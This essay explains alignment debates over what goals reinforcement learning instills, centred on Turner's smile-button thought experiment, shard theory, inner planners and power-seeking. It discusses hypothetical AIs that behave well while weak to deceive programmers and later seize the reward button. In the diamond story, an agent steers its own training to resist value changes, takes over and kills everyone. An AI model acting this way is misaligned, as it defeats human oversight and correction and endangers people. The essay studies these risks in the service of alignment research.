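# Alex Turner's Question About Rewarding an AI When It Makes You Smile

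## The question and the stories it disputes

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system by giving its actions a numerical score, the reward, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have argued for more than two decades about what goals a very capable system would have after such training. On 11 August 2022 one of them, Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, put a deliberately simple version of the question on the forum LessWrong. He asked what, concretely, goes wrong if you reward the system whenever it makes you smile.

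### The thought experiment

Turner imagined a huge neural network that controls a body and acts in the physical world and in some simulated ones. Before it receives any reward, the network is pretrained to predict several kinds of data, such as text and images. It also has a memory that carries information from one moment to the next. The RL algorithm is an unspecified future one, better than anything available in 2022, and includes a bonus for exploring the unfamiliar.

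You watch this agent through a webcam that it doesn't know about at first. When it does something that makes you smile, you press a button that rewards it. Meanwhile, the training gets harder, which Turner suggested doing through self-play in a population of agents, where each one faces others that improve as it does. He stipulated that the training continues until the agents are generally intelligent, which rules out the reply that the agent never becomes clever enough to matter. He then asked what happens next.

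The webcam points at the agent, and your face is somewhere else. So at least early in training, the agent gets rewards because of smiles it does not see, from a person it does not know is watching.

What a press does to the network is easy to misdescribe. The trained network embodies a policy, a way of choosing actions from what it observes. In policy gradient methods, a common family of RL algorithms, the simplest update rule is

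change in parameters = step size × reward × gradient of log π(action | observation)

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the action it took. Say the agent is facing someone at a kitchen table, and its policy tells a joke with probability 0.20 and otherwise goes on tidying. It tells the joke, you smile and press, and the reward is 1. If a single adjustable number (the log-odds of joking) governs the choice and the step size is 0.5, that number rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the probability of a joke in that situation goes from 0.20 to about 0.27. The reward enters this sum only as a multiplier on the adjustment. The policy need not receive it as an input, and nothing in the arithmetic places a thought about reward inside the network. Turner's own name for the button was the "antecedent-computation-reinforcer": it strengthens whatever computation came before the press. He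 left the algorithm open, so the example is only an illustration, but it is the picture to keep in mind when reading the older stories about smiles.

### Where the smile came from

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, seriously proposed the example as a safety measure twenty-one years before Turner took it up, in *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column in the journal *Computer Graphics* (Hibbard, 2001). He was arguing against controlling robots by rules, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. Rules are ambiguous, and he worried about a super-intelligent lawyer searching them for loopholes. He preferred to give machines emotions, by which he meant the values that reinforce their learning.

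Hibbard proposed that engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire these recognisers into more complex machines, so that our happiness would reinforce the machines' behaviour and our unhappiness would discourage it. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness, and those predictions would serve as values, perhaps alongside measures of health and wealth. Hibbard saw some of the dangers. If a machine aimed only to raise average happiness, the deaths of unhappy people might serve that aim, so he warned against reducing a machine's values to one number. He also wanted the machines to have no values that served their own interests.

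Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used this proposal as his example of technical failure, in which code does not do what its programmers think it does. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked whether a network that had learned to recognise smiling faces would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley as one. If so, a superintelligence built around that network might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

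After seeing a draft, Hibbard argued in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that its assumptions were contradictory, because the machine was intelligent enough to run a galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley from a person. Yudkowsky (2006), in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that extra intelligence does not help. Nobody hands the machine its code to check for mistakes, because "The AI *is* the code." While the machine is weak, it cannot make molecular smileys, so its trainers never get the chance to mark one as wrong. Once it can make them, the enormous number of tiny smiles outweighs the trainers' frowns.

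Yudkowsky's better point, in the same correspondence, was that a network can tell two things apart without classifying them the way somebody wants. Any network can tell a molecular smiley from a human smile, since the pixels differ. Whether it classifies both as smiles depends on the rule it learned from its examples. In a later email, Hibbard (2006) accepted that wording and kept his conclusion. People agree almost unanimously on what counts as a human, he argued, and a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to classify as they do if agreement with them reinforces its learning. By then he had given up hard-wired recognition for a design with two learning processes. One would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, reinforced by people's agreement, and the other would learn behaviour, reinforced by the happiness that the first recognised.

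Yudkowsky made the case at length in August 2008 in *Magical Categories*. He relies on a story, which he says may not be true, about a US Army neural network for spotting camouflaged tanks. The researchers trained it on 100 photographs and it classified another 100 perfectly, but in the Pentagon's tests it did no better than chance. All the photographs of tanks had been taken on cloudy days and all those of empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks.

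The story rests on a general counting argument. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept labels each possible image yes or no, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each new labelled photograph halves the number of concepts that fit the data, so a million photographs lower the exponent, 2^65,536, by only a million. What the network does with a new kind of image therefore depends on its inductive bias, which is a learning method's tendency to learn some rules rather than others.

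This shows only that a network could fit the labels while grouping smileys with smiles, not that it *would*. Hibbard's consensus answer has some force here, because a good enough learner may well classify ordinary cases as we do. It looks weakest on cases that nobody has considered yet, where there is no consensus to learn.

Near the end of the essay, though, Yudkowsky grants Hibbard a perfect recogniser and says the outcome is still terrible, because a machine that can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers while it is weak would, once superintelligent, wire a face into a permanent smile and start making copies. One reader commented that such a machine would behave well early on mainly to trick its programmers, since the few smiles it could earn honestly are trivial compared with the number it could manufacture later.

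This is slightly unfair to Hibbard, whose machines also consider voices, body language and predicted future happiness. A person whose face was wired to smile would presumably score badly on some of those. The extra cues make happiness harder to fake, but not impossible.

The wording closest to Turner's comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for satisfying the letter of a goal in a way that the people who set it would hate. In his example, quoted in Agar's *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), a machine given the goal "make us smile" would "Paralyze human facial musculatures into constant beaming smiles." Patching the goal does not help much. According to the philosopher John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom considers adding "without directly interfering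 with our facial muscles", and the machine then stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. The machine may understand that nobody meant this, but its goal is still to produce smiles, and it would use its knowledge of what the programmers meant only to pursue that goal.

### Two stories and the step they share

Turner named two replies he expected from readers. In one, the agent becomes intelligent, makes a treacherous turn, kills you and presses the reward button forever. In the other, it paralyses your face into a smile. The phrase "treacherous turn" comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), where it describes an AI that cooperates while it is weak and, once strong enough, strikes without warning and begins to shape the world by its own values. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, later summarised the button story in *Reward button alignment*, writing that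 an AI that wants you to press the button will want to seize it, and to wipe out humanity if necessary to stop anyone from turning it off.

Turner thought the button story possible but improbable. About the paralysed face he was blunter, calling it a speculative and unsupported claim about the inside of the network. Training would have to leave the agent with one dominant criterion for its decisions, and that criterion would have to coincide with the way a human onlooker describes the scene, as someone being made to smile. (Turner himself expected many motives, each tied to particular situations, and one commenter asked who had ever held the forced-smile view.)

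Both replies infer "this is what the agent wants" from "training rewarded this". That inference doesn't show in Bostrom's smile example, because the example involves no training. The programmers have given the machine a goal, and the only open question is how it will meet that goal. Hibbard's design comes close to this. A machine that predicts human happiness with a built-in recogniser and chooses its actions by that prediction does pursue what the recogniser measures, because its builders wired it to. Yudkowsky's worry about smileys is fair for a machine of that kind.

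Turner's agent has no such part. A person outside it presses a button, and the network changes. It takes a further argument to show that the agent would want presses, or smiles, but the older literature tends to define reward as the goal instead. Hibbard described RL as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means, and counted the reinforcement among the motives. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) attributes to Bostrom the similar view that the reinforcement signal is in effect the final goal, and that a machine can too easily short-circuit it. Petersen's example is a paperclip-making machine whose reward depends on camera images of big piles of paperclips, and which may learn to stare at photographs. That could happen, but Turner wanted to know what would determine whether it does.

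The agent does something that amuses or pleases you, you smile, and you press the button. These three events nearly always occur together in training, so you can't tell from the record of rewards which of them the agent has come to care about, if any.

Agents with these different goals could earn exactly the same rewards and still act differently once circumstances change. Suppose you are asleep one night and the agent is alone with the button in reach. An agent that wants presses will press it and start to think about who could stop it. An agent that wants smiles has no use for the button. It may wait until morning to tell you a new joke, or it may manipulate your face into a smile. An agent that came to value the tidy kitchen that made you smile last week will tidy the kitchen, whether or not you ever see it.

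The cause of your smiles also varies. You smiled at a joke on Monday, a clean floor on Tuesday and a clumsy fall on Wednesday, and each button press strengthened whatever the network was computing at the time. This is a problem for both standard replies, that the agent will mainly want smiles and that it will mainly want button presses. People derive these two different goals from the same training, so what training rewarded can't decide between them. Something else about the agent or its history has to.

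Turner was asking for a causal account of how a schedule of rewards turns into values inside the agent. It would have to describe what the network was computing at each press of the smile button, which of those computations the update strengthened, and what happens to them as the agent grows more capable and finds options it never had in training. Turner was not proposing the button as a way to make AI safe, and he thought something would probably go wrong with it. He complained that researchers were designing very complicated reward and feedback schemes while nobody, as far as he could tell, could predict the result of this relatively simple one.

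## Turner's answer: many situation-bound motives

A few weeks before he asked about smiles, Turner published the reasoning behind the question in *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022). He disputed the common expectation that a very capable system trained by RL will try to get as much reward as it can. He saw reward as a tool that shapes the network. Rewarding a robot for putting trash in a bin, for example, strengthens whatever the network does to notice trash, pick it up and put it away. He thought most practitioners instead treat reward as a statement of how good each outcome is, as he had himself throughout a PhD on RL theory.

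Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets lots of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. His example is pizza, whose taste triggers reward in your brain. A reward optimizer would take the reward and skip the pizza. The definition is only about choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward internally. For the smile agent, a fair test would be to let it choose between pressing a live button in an empty room and telling you a joke while the button is unplugged. The agent never faces that choice in ordinary training, because every smile is followed by a button press.

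### What an update does to the network

Suppose you eat the pizza with friends after thinking that it would be fun to see them and that the pizza shop was nearby. When the reward comes, your brain reinforces the thoughts and decisions that led to it, making them more likely in similar situations. None of them was about reward, so no thought about reward gets stronger. If you had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", your brain would have reinforced that thought, and after enough repetitions you might come to care about reward itself. Turner accepts that this can happen but denies that it happens automatically.

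The mathematics has the same shape. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common estimate of the policy gradient as

ĝ = average over steps t of [ ∇θ log πθ(a_t | s_t) × Â_t ]

Apart from the step size, this is the previous section's update rule averaged over many steps, with Â_t in place of the raw reward. θ is the network's adjustable numbers, s_t is the situation at step t, and a_t is the action the agent took in it. ∇θ gives the direction of change in θ that most quickly raises the logarithm of that action's probability. Â_t, the estimated advantage, is how much better things went after the action than the algorithm predicted, so a fully predicted smile does not change θ.

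In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as Schulman and colleagues' PPO and the older REINFORCE. In a model-free method, the network maps its observations directly to an action, without predicting the results of several plans and choosing among them.

For a worked example, say the agent is near a person and either tells a joke or stands idle, each with probability 0.5. It keeps a score H for each action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

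π(joke) = e^H(joke) / (e^H(joke) + e^H(idle))

Both scores start at 0. *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms*, a set of McGill University lecture slides, gives the update. The score of the action taken changes by α(R − R̄)(1 − π), and the score of every other action changes by −α(R − R̄)π, where π is that action's own probability. R is the reward, R̄ is a baseline (usually the average reward so far) and α is the learning rate. Set the baseline to 0 and the learning rate to 1. The agent tells the joke, you smile and press, and R is 1:

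H(joke) = 0 + 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.5

H(idle) = 0 − 1 × 1 × 0.5 = −0.5

new π(joke) = e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.73

PPO would make a smaller update. With the setting that did best in Schulman and colleagues' tests on simulated robots, it stops reinforcing an action once the action's probability has grown by a fifth, to 0.6 in this case.

The update rule is derived from how expected reward changes as the scores change. If a joke always earns 1 and idling earns 0, expected reward is π(joke), and its slope with respect to H(joke) is π(1 − π), which is 0.25 when π(joke) is 0.5. The algorithm doesn't have direct access to that slope, only to the results of what the agent tries. Half the time the agent jokes and the score rises by 0.5. The other half it idles and earns nothing, so the score doesn't change. The average change is 0.25, which equals the slope. The general proof writes the slope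 as a sum over actions, then multiplies and divides each term by the action's probability, which turns the sum into an average over the actions the agent takes.

RL maximises reward in the sense that training increases it on average. But in this example, training produces a pair of scores, and neither is a desire for reward.

Now add a third action, taking the button, with probability 0.01, and give the other two 0.495 each. If the agent jokes and you press, the button's score falls by 0.01 and its probability drops to about 0.009. However many jokes you reward, taking the button earns no credit, because the agent never did it. (With a baseline above zero, idling that earned less than the baseline would slightly raise the scores of all the other actions, including this one.) A lot depends on whether the agent ever tries it. If the agent takes the button once and gets a reward of 1, the score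 rises by 0.99 and the probability rises from 0.01 to about 0.04.

Turner advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can predict what pressing it would do, just as you would keep cocaine out of a crib. He also rejects the theorems that seem to guarantee a reward-maximising agent. Value iteration, one of the methods these theorems cover, keeps a table of each state's value and passes high values back to the states that lead there. If drugs on the other side of the world would be hugely rewarding, an agent following the table will eventually cross the world to get them. Turner argues that no real agent learns this way, because one that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself. That seems right about trying every action, but it is less reassuring about one button within reach, especially since his smile agent gets a bonus for exploring.

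The example's largest omission is generalisation between situations. It gives each action a separate score in one situation, whereas a network uses the same parameters everywhere, so pressing the button for a joke at the kitchen table also changes what the agent does at a funeral. Turner thinks updates tend to follow concepts the network already has. If you already run from wolves and a bear frightens you, you may learn to run from large furry animals in general. Generalisation can also make the agent more likely to take an action it has never tried. Rewarded jokes might generalise to telling jokes, pleasing people, or getting the button pressed, and the formula doesn't determine which.

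### Shards

Turner and Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, based a theory of values on this picture of reward and called it shard theory. *Shard Theory*, an overview from August 2022, describes it as a research programme to explain how the reinforcement that people and machines receive relates to the values they learn. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active in situations like those where it led to reward.

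The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoc, uses a smile as the example in its short summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). When you see a friend smile, your brain's reward centre activates, and the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke, get stronger. Over time these thoughts form a "friendship" shard, which affects your decisions when friends are involved.

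The smile agent would pick up many influences of this kind. For example, one might lead it to tell a joke when it is near a person, and another to clean when it is near a dirty floor. If a person is standing on a dirty floor, both influences affect the decision, and the agent does whatever they together favour most.

Once the agent can predict its own behaviour, it might notice that it keeps breaking off to joke with passers-by and never finishes the floors, although a better routine would allow more jokes and more clean floors. Its motives to joke and to clean would both push it towards that routine. Turner calls this a values handshake, a metaphor for the agent adopting plans that serve several strong motives at once. He expects that repeated handshakes could merge the shards into one consistent set of preferences. The new plans may do very little for motives that are weak or inactive when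 the agent adopts them.

In 2022 there was little evidence for this view. Turner pointed to humans, the only general intelligences then known, and to videos of small trained agents that pursued the wrong goal, which he counted as weak to moderate support. He wanted researchers to settle the question by looking inside neural networks.

### A training story about diamonds

In October 2022 Turner told a much longer story about training an AI to make lots of diamonds. Diamonds let him set aside the complexity of human values. An AI that makes the diamonds counts as a success even if it kills everyone. He said he was inventing the details and that many would turn out to be wrong.

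The network first learns to predict data and to imitate people, including people walking towards diamonds, so it has a concept of a diamond before it is rewarded. The trainers then reward it for approaching a diamond, and Turner expects the easiest change to the network to be something like "if there is a diamond, move towards it". To weaken competing rules such as "go to shiny things", the trainers replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object, and penalise the agent for approaching. They do this early, before the agent understands training well enough to fake the right behaviour.

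The agent then trains on harder tasks, such as mazes and chess, always with a diamond at the end. The diamond shard is active in every success, so it grows strong in a wide range of situations. The trainers also offer the agent a choice between two diamonds for certain, with a negative reward, and a 50% chance of five, with a positive reward. This favours influences that aim for more diamonds on average, though Turner admits it may also make the agent care somewhat about reward.

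Eventually the agent understands its own training. It sees that further updates could make it care less about diamonds, predicts that it would then make fewer of them, and steers its training to prevent this. It has also learned to seek power, which helped with many tasks. It takes over, kills everyone and reconciles its remaining shards. For example, an urge to look at nearby diamonds might have made it miss a chance to acquire a hundred distant ones, so it changes itself to get the hundred first and look afterwards. The shards it reconciles include ones for power, games, reward and, weakly, human approval, but those for diamonds dominate.

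Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, replied in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022). He thought that training focused on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds. He added that, without great care, training would also produce goals about glittering things, stones cut in particular styles, or being near diamonds, rather than about diamonds existing. Turner asked why these goals would replace the diamond goal instead of existing alongside it. But he agreed that getting the diamond shard to form properly is hard, and called this one of the main ways he expected the story to fail. He hoped that fairly simple interventions would fix the problem.

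A commenter raised a problem that seems worse to me than stray glittering things. If the trainers sometimes reward the wrong object, an agent that tracks how they hand out rewards will do better than one that tracks diamonds.

On Turner's account, training on smiles should produce a wider range of motives than training on diamonds. In the diamond story, the agent can plainly see a diamond at every button press. The presses for smiles follow jokes, clean floors and clumsy falls, and the agent doesn't see the smile they have in common, at least early on.

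### What Turner expected from the smile button

Turner predicted a wide variety of motives, each steering the AI towards something that used to go along with reward. He thought something would probably go wrong but couldn't say precisely what, and he suspected he could write plausible stories in which things end up "bad but not horrible".

Turner was 80% confident that it is very hard to train an agent whose settled values contain only the quantities people usually discuss, such as the number of diamonds or happy people, or the reward signal. By settled values he meant what the agent maximises after it has reflected and resolved its internal conflicts. He expected these values to also include odder quantities, such as how often the agent has to look at a cube in a blue room, or how much risk of death it feels it has run.

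The 80% is about how hard it is to get such a tidy result, not about whether the smile agent turns out tolerable. An agent with a strange mixture of values could still maximise that mixture ruthlessly. Turner didn't spell out a "bad but not horrible" ending. One might be a world in which the agent runs most things for its own peculiar purposes but keeps people around because it still likes telling them jokes. But the agent in the diamond story had a shard for human approval and killed everyone anyway. Having many motives helps people only if the motives that involve them are strong enough to affect the final compromise among them all.

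### How far the argument reaches

Turner's argument defeats the claim that RL produces reward-maximisers by definition. The argument was worth making because people did hold something close to that view. Turner reports that Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer, claimed at an alignment workshop that trained systems maximise reward by default, and was incredulous when Turner disagreed. *Reward is not the optimization target* also cleared up a similar confusion for Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed it on LessWrong. Järviniemi later stressed that reward-seeking is fully compatible with the essay's main point, and thought various forms of reward-seeking very likely.

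Turner disagrees with the common argument that training must select for agents that want reward because it selects for agents that get high reward. He answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly don't pursue it. He adds that selection equally favours everything that goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for getting reward.

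If training favours all of these motives equally, it gives no reason either to expect a reward-seeker or to rule one out. Turner asks why anyone would single out thoughts about reward rather than thoughts about the blue walls of the training room. One good reason appears in his own essay. When an agent trains on many different tasks, every task can strengthen a motive to get reward, while solving mazes strengthens only maze-related motives. The smile agent also trains on many different tasks.

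Turner's positive case against reward-seeking is that an agent that already cares about putting trash away will see that pressing the button would change its values and leave trash lying around, so it will decide against pressing. This works if the agent cares about trash before it understands the button. Even then, as Pope remarked, the agent would probably want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values, which may still worry the person holding it.

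The evidence from people is also mixed. Turner says that most people don't devote their lives to stimulating their own reward circuits, which he attributes to their caring about other things, such as dogs. But he also guesses that most people, unless they were really hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. People who chose that way would seem to fail his own test, though he was unsure how pleasure relates to reward in the brain.

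The 2023 note matters for the smile question because the smile agent is pretrained and its algorithm could well involve planning. Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed what pretraining would change, and he later revised his view of it. Critics argue that the argument doesn't apply to pretrained or planning agents at all.

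## Replies that expect a simpler goal or a grab for power

Several people who answered Turner agreed that the agent might want neither smiles nor button presses, but they objected to his idea of many motives, each active in particular situations. Some thought training would produce a simpler goal. Others thought that as the agent became more capable, it would merge its motives into a few large ambitions or start gathering power.

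### Would training favour a single planner?

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought Turner had left out compression. Many different settings of a network's parameters can earn the same reward, and the fewer parameters a behavior needs set to specific values, the more settings will produce it. Suppose a network has 100 parameters with ten possible values each. If earning full reward through a collection of habits requires exact values for 60 parameters, the other 40 can take any value, so 10^40 networks work that way. If a planner with one goal needs exact values for only 40, 10^60 networks work that way. A network picked at random from those that earn full reward would then almost certainly be a planner.

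These numbers are only illustrative, but the assumption that the planner needs fewer parameters is important. Wentworth's reason for it was that a collection of habits has to store a separate response to each situation, such as the dirty floor or the bored guest, whereas a planner stores a goal and a procedure for working out responses. He took this argument from the paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* and extended it to the goals themselves. He guessed that human values grow out of some tens of simple drives, and that a trained network would probably have fewer. He concluded that one could probably rule out Turner's spread of motives. But he didn't claim that the goal would be smiles or button presses, since some other simple goal might track the reward almost perfectly.

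Turner replied that constantly searching for the best plan wastes computation outside tiny mazes. An agent does better to store the results of earlier thinking and use the time for something else. These stored results are much like the situation-bound motives he had described. He also pointed out that humans don't search in every situation for the best way to achieve one simple objective.

A few days later Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, developed the point about computation. A short program can still take a long time to run. His extreme example is bogosort, a tiny program that sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it happens to be in order, which can take almost forever. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, works within fixed limits on computation and memory. Vendrov suggested limits of 50 steps in sequence,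 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory. Comparing options uses up resources that the network could otherwise use for a better habit. He allowed an exception for tasks such as randomised mazes, where there are few shortcuts to learn.

Vendrov also doubted that training favours short descriptions. He argued that if most parameters were free to vary, engineers should be able to shrink a language model like GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but in practice performance fell sharply after about a halving. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, answered that a network with half its directions free would already take up an enormous share of the possibilities. That seems right, and it answers Vendrov's objection to the general idea of compression. But it doesn't show that planners leave more parameters free than habits do, which Wentworth's argument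 requires. One commenter found that claim intuitive but knew of no explicit evidence for it.

Part of the disagreement was about the word "search". Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, complained that his critics were imagining a machine that lists complete plans and throws out the bad ones. People planning a trip to the grocery store instead look for a gap in the calendar first, because time is scarce, then choose a store near wherever they will be, and then remember that the frozen food has to go straight home. Wentworth expected trained networks to contain a general problem-solver that takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan. It has to accept many goals because big problems break into smaller ones. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, you may first need a route to Sacramento.

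This version is more plausible, and it moved Vendrov "substantially" towards expecting planners inside networks, although he still rejected the argument from compactness. He thought the point about breaking problems down applied only to recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. Turner's imagined agent is recurrent. Even so, three months later *Searching for Search* (2022) reported that researchers had very little idea which algorithms networks learn, or even what counts as search.

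The restatement also weakens Wentworth's original conclusion, because a problem-solver that accepts any goal has no particular goal built in. The agent could use the same planner to find a good joke when a person is near and the mop when the floor is dirty. Turner replied that this was roughly what he had meant.

Another commenter argued similarly that if a planner is a compact way to generate many plans, a network could also have a compact way to generate many goals, depending on where it is and what it believes. Someone objected that this is just a single goal under another name, as "winning" is one goal whether you play chess or football. The commenter replied that a process that produces goals is no more a goal than a language model is a collection of sentences. The distinction could affect what the agent does. Suppose its rule is to work out what would please whoever is in the room.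 In an empty room, that rule may produce no goal, whereas an agent with a standing goal of pleasing people would use the time to prepare.

### Planning inside Sokoban networks

Researchers now have direct evidence that training can produce an inner planner. It comes from networks trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The networks have a memory and do three rounds of computation before each move. Their training is model-free, so nobody gives them a model of the game or a planning procedure.

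Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained one of these networks for 250 million steps on levels with four boxes. They then trained simple classifiers to read two facts about each square from the network's internal activity: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Classifiers given the internal activity did far better than classifiers given only the board. Together, the answers for all the squares form a map of what the agent is going to do. The researchers saw these maps grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and saw the network drop routes that turned out to be blocked. They could make the agent follow a different plan by altering the maps.

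Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board, and 59 of them hold parts of the future route. Erasing what those channels remembered from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Because the two groups differ in size, the researchers also erased a random 37 of the route channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%. When they rewrote the routes directly to produce a different move, the agent made that move 88.1% of the time. The connections between the channels extend a route square by square, and when a route hits an obstacle, they pass a negative signal back along it so that an alternative can take over. Strengthening these connections by a factor of 1.4 let a network trained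 on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level. Four other networks, trained from different random starting points, had the same kind of channels and connections.

So planning isn't too demanding for a network to learn. The result also complicates Turner's choice to limit his reward essay to model-free methods, because these methods can produce an agent that works out the consequences of its actions.

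The evidence supports Wentworth's view that planners will be the norm less strongly. Sokoban is close to the exception Vendrov allowed, because its levels vary and have few shortcuts, and the network has the recurrent memory he thought planning would need. The planner is also specialised, since much of it consists of knowledge about how boxes move. Most importantly, every level rewards the same achievement, so training gives the network no cause to form several goals. We therefore can't learn from the game whether an agent rewarded for jokes, clean floors and clumsy falls would use its planner to pursue one goal or many.

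### Goals upstream of the smile

Another commenter started from the order in which the agent discovers things. The agent acts, the action changes something in the room, the change makes you smile, and you press the button. At first the agent understands only the events closest to its own action. Because training rewards it from the start, it learns to control those events before it can model you or the button, and controlling them might already earn more than 90% of the possible reward.

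The commenter thought that "friction" would often keep the agent from switching to the button, even once it understands the whole chain. An agent tends to keep a habit with a long record of success rather than switch to an untested one. A new habit will displace the old one if it works ten times as well, but not if it works only 1.1 times as well.

One version of the argument is about how often the agent uses each habit. Suppose it uses the old habit nine times in ten, for a reward of 1 per use, and the new habit once in ten. The old habit then gives an average reward of 0.9 per turn. The new habit gives an average of 0.11 if its reward is 1.1 per use, and 1.0, more than the old habit, if its reward is 10 per use.

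The simple update rule from the previous section doesn't quite work like this, because rewarding either habit also lowers the other's score. With no baseline, the new habit's score changes on average by

α × 0.9 × 0.1 × (new reward − old reward)

which comes to 0.81α if the new habit earns 10 and 0.009α if it earns 1.1. The slightly better habit still gains ground, but ninety times more slowly. Friction of this kind is a delay rather than a barrier. It would still matter if training ended first, or if the agent became clever enough in the meantime to protect the goals it already had. *Convergence Towards World-Models*, an essay that works through the same toy model, gets a real barrier by assuming that habits with a better record have more weight and usually win when two of them conflict.

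On this account, the two standard stories, that the agent comes to value your smiling or the button press, are about equally unlikely, since the two events are only one step apart. The agent is more likely to value something earlier in the causal chain, possibly something very strange. Pretraining weakens this account, because Turner's agent has learned a great deal about the world before its first reward. Another commenter pointed out that a pretrained model already knows what a reward button does.

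Small game-playing agents do learn goals that only correlated with reward in training. The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game that Lauro Langosco and colleagues used in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, often ignoring the coin. This supports the general expectation of proxy goals. It doesn't test the explanation from distance, because the coin and the end of the level were in the same place during training, so neither was further upstream. It also leaves open whether the agent had a goal of reaching the end or just a habit of running right.

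Turner helped run the experiment closest to his own picture. Ulisse Mini, Turner and colleagues, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), examined a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze. They found eleven channels that tracked the cheese and could partly redirect the agent by changing them. The network had acquired at least two goals and pursued them in different situations, as Turner would expect. But the two goals had almost never conflicted in training, so training had rarely required a choice between them. An agent that faced such conflicts for years might well resolve them.

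### From many motives to large ambitions

One commenter expected less intelligent systems to have the scattered motives Turner described, and more intelligent ones to unify those motives into higher-level concepts that correspond to large-scale goals. Richard Ngo (2022) had made a similar case in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* the day before Turner posted his question.

Ngo distinguishes systems that follow heuristics, where a situation leads straight to an action, from systems that pursue goals, which represent possible outcomes and choose among them by their value. He thought most systems in 2022 followed heuristics, but found it hard to imagine a system carrying out a sophisticated real-world strategy without in some sense knowing what it was aiming for. More capable systems would think in more general concepts, and a goal stated in general concepts has no natural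 stopping point. Human goals, for example, evolved in small groups with small territories, yet some people now pursue them on the scale of the planet.

In the smile agent, an urge to tell this person a joke might become a goal of making people laugh. Ngo saw little reason for that goal to stop at a reasonable number of the world's billions of people. This step is the least secure part of the argument. You can understand what a clean kitchen is anywhere in the world and want only your own to be clean. The human example shows that goals can grow this way, but not that most do.

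*Convergence Towards World-Models* describes several ways an agent's motives could merge. In the simplest, all the motives share one planner and take turns controlling it, as they may do in humans, which would leave Turner's spread intact. The agent might instead consistently pursue a weighted average of its motives, which resembles the values handshake that Turner expected. The motive with the best planner could also take over the whole system, which the essay describes as unlikely. Turner's 80% was about what an agent values after it has settled its conflicts, so he and his critics agreed that some merging would happen but disagreed about how simple the result would be.

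Another commenter thought the details hardly mattered. They said smiles could reinforce a huge number of influences, such as making certain things believe that all is well, promoting certain physical arrangements, or stimulating whatever delivers the reward. They argued that an agent pursuing almost any of these as a coherent goal will do better by gathering resources and disempowering people.

A small calculation shows why this is plausible. Say an agent must choose between two doors. The first leads to one possible future and the second to a choice of nine. If you know nothing about the agent's goal and treat each of the ten futures as equally likely to be its favourite, there is a 90% chance that the favourite is behind the second door. Money, computers and freedom from interference also keep more futures open. Turner knew this idea. He and his colleagues published a formal version in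 2021, which Ngo cites, and the diamond-making agent in Turner's own story takes over the world.

The calculation assumes that every goal is equally likely, whereas training on smiles favours goals to do with jokes, kitchens and people. Ngo answers that a goal that is good for people must rule out every harmful strategy the agent can think of, which gets harder as the agent gets better at thinking of them. A more serious limit is that the argument applies only if the motives have already become ambitious. Gaining power does not help satisfy an impulse to mop that is active only beside a dirty floor, so if the motives stay that local, there is little reason to expect a grab for power.

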